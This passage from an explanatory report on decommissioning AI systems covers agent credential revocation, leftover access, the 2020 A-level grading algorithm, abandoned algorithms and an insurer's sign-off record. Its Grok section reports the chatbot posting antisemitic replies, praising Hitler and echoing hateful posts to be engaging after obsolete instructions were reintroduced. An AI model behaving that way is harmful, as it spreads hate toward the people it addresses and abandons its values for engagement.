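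Whether revoking one token cancels others depends on the service. *ResidualAuth* (2026) notes that a common standard for exchanging one token for another does not require a lasting link between them. Vault, a program that manages credentials, normally revokes a token's "children" along with it, but also allows "orphan" tokens that have no parent. The insurer should check which rule each service follows.

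The insurer also has to remove the agent's identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes ending an agent's session from removing its identity, which includes taking its name off every access list and transferring or closing whatever it owns. For the repair agent, this covers its logins at garages, its account with the glass supplier and its mailbox. Ideally, according to the paper, the identity is deleted from the central directory. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) instead recommends marking it as "retired" to preserve the audit records. Retired status suits the insurer better, provided the entry has no permissions left.

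An agent's influence can also persist in summaries, search indexes and saved plans that other agents read. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends isolating this material and recording where it came from before deleting any of it.

#### How often access survives

The survey evidence on this is indirect. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Most of their organisations had agents active in core systems, with responsibility for the agents' access split. In another survey, by the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, 44% of respondents used or planned to use static keys for agents, and only 18% were highly confident that their systems could manage agents' identities.

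A static key works until somebody revokes it, so a forgotten one can stay valid for years. According to SC Media's *Survey*, 92% of firms in a study by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, did not change machine credentials every 90 days. Claw Times reports that the Cloud Security Alliance calls the build-up of forgotten agents "retirement debt".

Attackers exploit poorly managed credentials. In a survey of 5,000 IT and security leaders reported by ASIS International, 40.6% blamed identity-based attacks partly on weak management of machine identities. That category includes both abandoned service accounts and keys that programmers left in code, so the share due to retired systems is unknown. Security companies also have a commercial interest in some of these surveys. The figures justify checking every retired agent, but they can't be used to estimate how many keep their access.

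Official US guidance is still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a draft NIST project in February. The NCCoE is still asking for comments through the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

### Old code in Grok

Retired code can do harm if a working system can still reach it, as Knight Capital's unused trading function did. xAI blamed a similar mistake for its chatbot Grok's behaviour in July 2025, in an account quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

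At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that fed into Grok's replies on the social network X. The update brought in instructions that developers had marked as obsolete. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, reply like a human and be engaging. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

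xAI noticed the problem the next morning and ran ablations to find the lines responsible. It concluded that they had made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and echo hateful posts in the same thread. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X, although Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that people could still use it privately. xAI said it had removed the deprecated code and restructured the entire system. It also began publishing the new system prompt.

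This explanation is plausible, but it comes from a company with an interest in calling the episode an accident. A few days earlier, its owner, Elon Musk, had promoted an update meant to improve Grok significantly. Outsiders can't easily judge how much of the behaviour came from old code and how much from deliberate changes. The account Engadget quotes also doesn't explain why an update could still bring obsolete instructions back into use.

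The insurer could easily make the mistake that xAI describes. If the instruction that caused the windscreen refusals stays in a shared folder of prompts, an engineer may copy it into the replacement system, which would make 3,200 decisions in 16 hours. Once the insurer has sealed its archive, no other copy should remain where engineers build software. The insurer can also use a program to block any new release that contains the retired lines. The program will miss a reworded version, but the old windscreen claims in the insurer's release tests should reveal it.

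### The algorithmic imprint

Removing all of a system's code does not undo the work people did to supply it with data. *The Algorithmic Imprint* (Ehsan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) studies this in the grading of the 2020 A-levels, British school-leaving exams that students take in more than 160 countries. NIST cites the paper in its Playbook entry for GOVERN 1.7.

When the pandemic stopped the exams, the exam boards asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and rank the students in each subject, with no ties. An algorithm then adjusted the estimates using the ranking and the school's past results. The boards released the adjusted grades on 11 August, and students in many countries protested. On 17 August, the Cambridge board withdrew those grades worldwide and used the teachers' estimates instead.

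The researchers chose Bangladesh partly because the press had paid little attention to events outside Britain. They held 103 informal conversations from September 2020. From July 2021, they interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers, for about an hour on average, and then interviewed 44 of the 47 again. In the second round, they introduced the idea of an "algorithmic imprint", an effect that outlasts the algorithm, and asked participants to reconsider the events with it in mind.

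The main finding is that students' final grades still reflected a ranking that only the algorithm had required. The algorithm could not handle ties, so teachers had to put students in order even when they saw no difference between them. Every teacher said they would have graded differently without the ranking. But the boards did not ask for new grades when they dropped the algorithm, and one teacher said that "the ghost of the algorithm is still there". All 33 students ended up with the same grades or better ones.

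The algorithm's other requirements suited Bangladesh poorly. Students there often do most of their studying in the two months before an exam, and few of the participants' schools had kept rigorous records of earlier work. Schools improvised tests to make up for this, and many students used the answer keys. Teachers had marked practice exams harshly to motivate their students, and many expected the algorithm to correct for it. When it did not, students blamed the teachers, one of whom had 83 missed calls in two hours.

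#### How much one case can establish

The study shows convincingly that the ranking outlasted the algorithm, because the boards kept grades that teachers had prepared under the old rules. It provides much weaker evidence of how much the ranking changed those grades. The researchers had no grades that the same teachers had given without a ranking, and they relied on memories about a year old. They also introduced their theory in the second round, which may have encouraged people to agree with it. The boards' demands might have done less damage in a country with better school records.

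By contrast, *Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics* (2023) tells students that the algorithm in the British case "had no impact" on final grades. This may be true of the final calculation, but it leaves out the grades that teachers had already shaped to suit the algorithm. A reviewer can use the Bangladeshi case to decide where to look, but not to estimate how common such effects are.

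#### Other abandoned algorithms

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined campaigns against 40 systems, 24 of which had been abandoned by at least one owner. Most owners who abandoned a system already in use did not reconsider its past decisions. The paper found no sign, for example, that employers had looked again at rejected résumés. Idaho was an exception, because a legal settlement restored the original care budgets of people whose benefits an algorithm had cut. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people who had sued over similar cuts, but nothing to hundreds of others.

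The researchers used public documents, so they may have missed corrections that organisations made quietly. They also favoured cases with plenty of public information. Organisations that face less publicity have less reason to make amends, so the true rate of correction could be even lower.

An abandoned product can also return under another name. A month after Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a system for predicting crime, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. SoundThinking later acquired some of Geolitica's technology and continued to maintain versions of it. An insurer that retires a purchased model should ask the vendor whether its other products contain the model.

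*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) sorts what a retired AI system leaves behind into six kinds: lost trust, responsibility that nobody has accepted, lost skills, contaminated data, leftover procedures and harm that nobody has put right. The paper's best evidence is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud, and a parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Johnson and colleagues write that the government paid €30,000 to every falsely accused family, but Frimpong cites 2021 government reports that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received payments. An organisation should therefore count only the payments that people have received.

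Frimpong acknowledges that the other example, a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, is much weaker because there is no independent account of how the tool affected later hiring. There is good evidence that organisations leave past decisions uncorrected, but the evidence on staff habits comes mostly from interviews and inference.

### What the claims system leaves behind

**Past refusals.** Paying a wrongly refused claim may not undo all the effects of the refusal. Suppose the insurer's pricing program adds 10% to the premium of anyone with a refused claim. If the insurer pays the 288 valid windscreen claims but leaves the refusals on file, each of those customers keeps paying an extra $90 a year on a $900 premium, or about $26,000 a year in total. The insurer should correct the records, recalculate the premiums and refund the difference.

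Staff may have copied the system's scores into their notes in customer files. A file might still show "high risk, 82" after staff have forgotten what 82 meant, and a call handler might treat that customer with suspicion. The insurer may have to keep the scores as evidence, but it can move them to the archive, label each with the release that produced it and remove them from everyday screens. It can then check 300 files at random. If none still shows a score, probably fewer than 1% of all files do.

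Suppose the fraud team has trained a model on past investigations, and the old system's scores determined which claims investigators saw. The true fraud rate is 2% for both motorcycle claims and other claims. But the old system gave motorcycle claims high scores, so investigators caught three-quarters of the fraud in those claims and only a quarter of the fraud in others. The records therefore show fraud in 1.5% of motorcycle claims and 0.5% of others. A model trained on these records will rate motorcycle claims as three times as likely to be fraudulent, and it will keep sending investigators to them after the old system is gone.

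Removing the old score from the model's inputs does not fix this, because the bias is also in the record of who committed fraud. The insurer needs to investigate some claims at random. In 1,000 motorcycle claims and 1,000 others, it should find about 20 frauds in each group if the risk is equal, and about three times as many among the motorcycle claims as among the others if the model is right. At 120 investigations a day, these 2,000 would take the team about 17 days, so it would be sensible to spread them over several months.

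The insurer can delete the rule about asking for receipts when a score is above 70, but assessors may remember which claims used to score highly and keep asking out of habit. If they request receipts for 30% of motorcycle claims and 10% of car claims of similar value, the insurer should find out why. There may be a good reason, such as expensive accessories. If it is only habit, the assessors need new instructions, and the insurer should compare the rates again a month later.

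### How long to keep watching

Under MANAGE 2.2, NIST suggests collecting feedback from users and affected groups on harm that decommissioning may cause, but it doesn't say for how long. For the claims system, 13 months is reasonable, because every monthly and yearly job will run at least once in that time. The insurer could check daily for two weeks, weekly until day 90, and monthly after that. A retired film recommender might need only a month.

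The insurer should end the monitoring only when:

- nothing has called the old address or tried an old key for 90 days, apart from the weekly test calls
- every job that used the scores has run successfully without them
- every open appeal has an answer, and customers have received the money the insurer owes them
- the fraud model has passed its test on randomly chosen claims
- two monthly samples in a row reveal no unexplained difference in how assessors treat claims that used to score highly.

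An unexplained call restarts the 90 days. If one condition is still unmet after 13 months, the insurer can keep checking only that condition.

### The sign-off record

The final document should list who confirmed each point, on what evidence, and who is responsible for anything unfinished. Partway through the monitoring period, the insurer's record might look like this:

| Item | Who checked it | Evidence | Result | What remains, and who owns it |
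|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and jobs | Infrastructure manager | 90 days of logs, with test calls | Confirmed so far | A yearly job due in March: infrastructure manager |
| Keys and accounts | Security officer | A failed login for each | Confirmed | Nothing |
| Repair agent's access | Security officer | Replies from garages and suppliers | Indeterminate | One supplier has not replied: head of repairs |
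| Tablet model | Auditor | Reports from 58 of 60 tablets | Indeterminate | Two missing tablets: inspections manager |
| Supplier copies and billing | Purchasing manager | Deletion letters and two invoices | Confirmed | Nothing |
| Old code and prompts | Engineer from another team | Code search and a blocked test release | Confirmed | The sealed archive: records manager |
| Wrongful refusals | Auditor | Bank records for 281 of 288 payments | Unfinished | Seven customers to trace: head of claims |
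| Fraud model | Auditor | Random investigations | Failed | Retraining by June: head of fraud |
| Inventory | Risk officer | Entry marked "retired" | Confirmed | Yearly test of the archive: records manager |

Under MANAGE 1.4, NIST suggests recording whether the organisation has accepted each remaining risk, transferred it or done only a little to reduce it. An executive with the budget to fix the unfinished items should make each of these decisions and sign for it. The record should give each item's owner by name and job title, along with a successor in case they leave.

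Frimpong points out that a frank record of this kind could help someone sue the organisation that wrote it, so few organisations will volunteer one. Frimpong proposes that regulators or large customers require the record, with some legal protection for honest reporting. That seems right, since otherwise the organisations with the most to hide would be the least likely to keep one.

A reviewer can test the record by repeating two of its checks, such as trying an old key and phoning a supplier. The reviewer should also ask each owner what they have done about their item in the past month. If an owner has never heard of the item, the insurer should record it as having no owner and reassign it.
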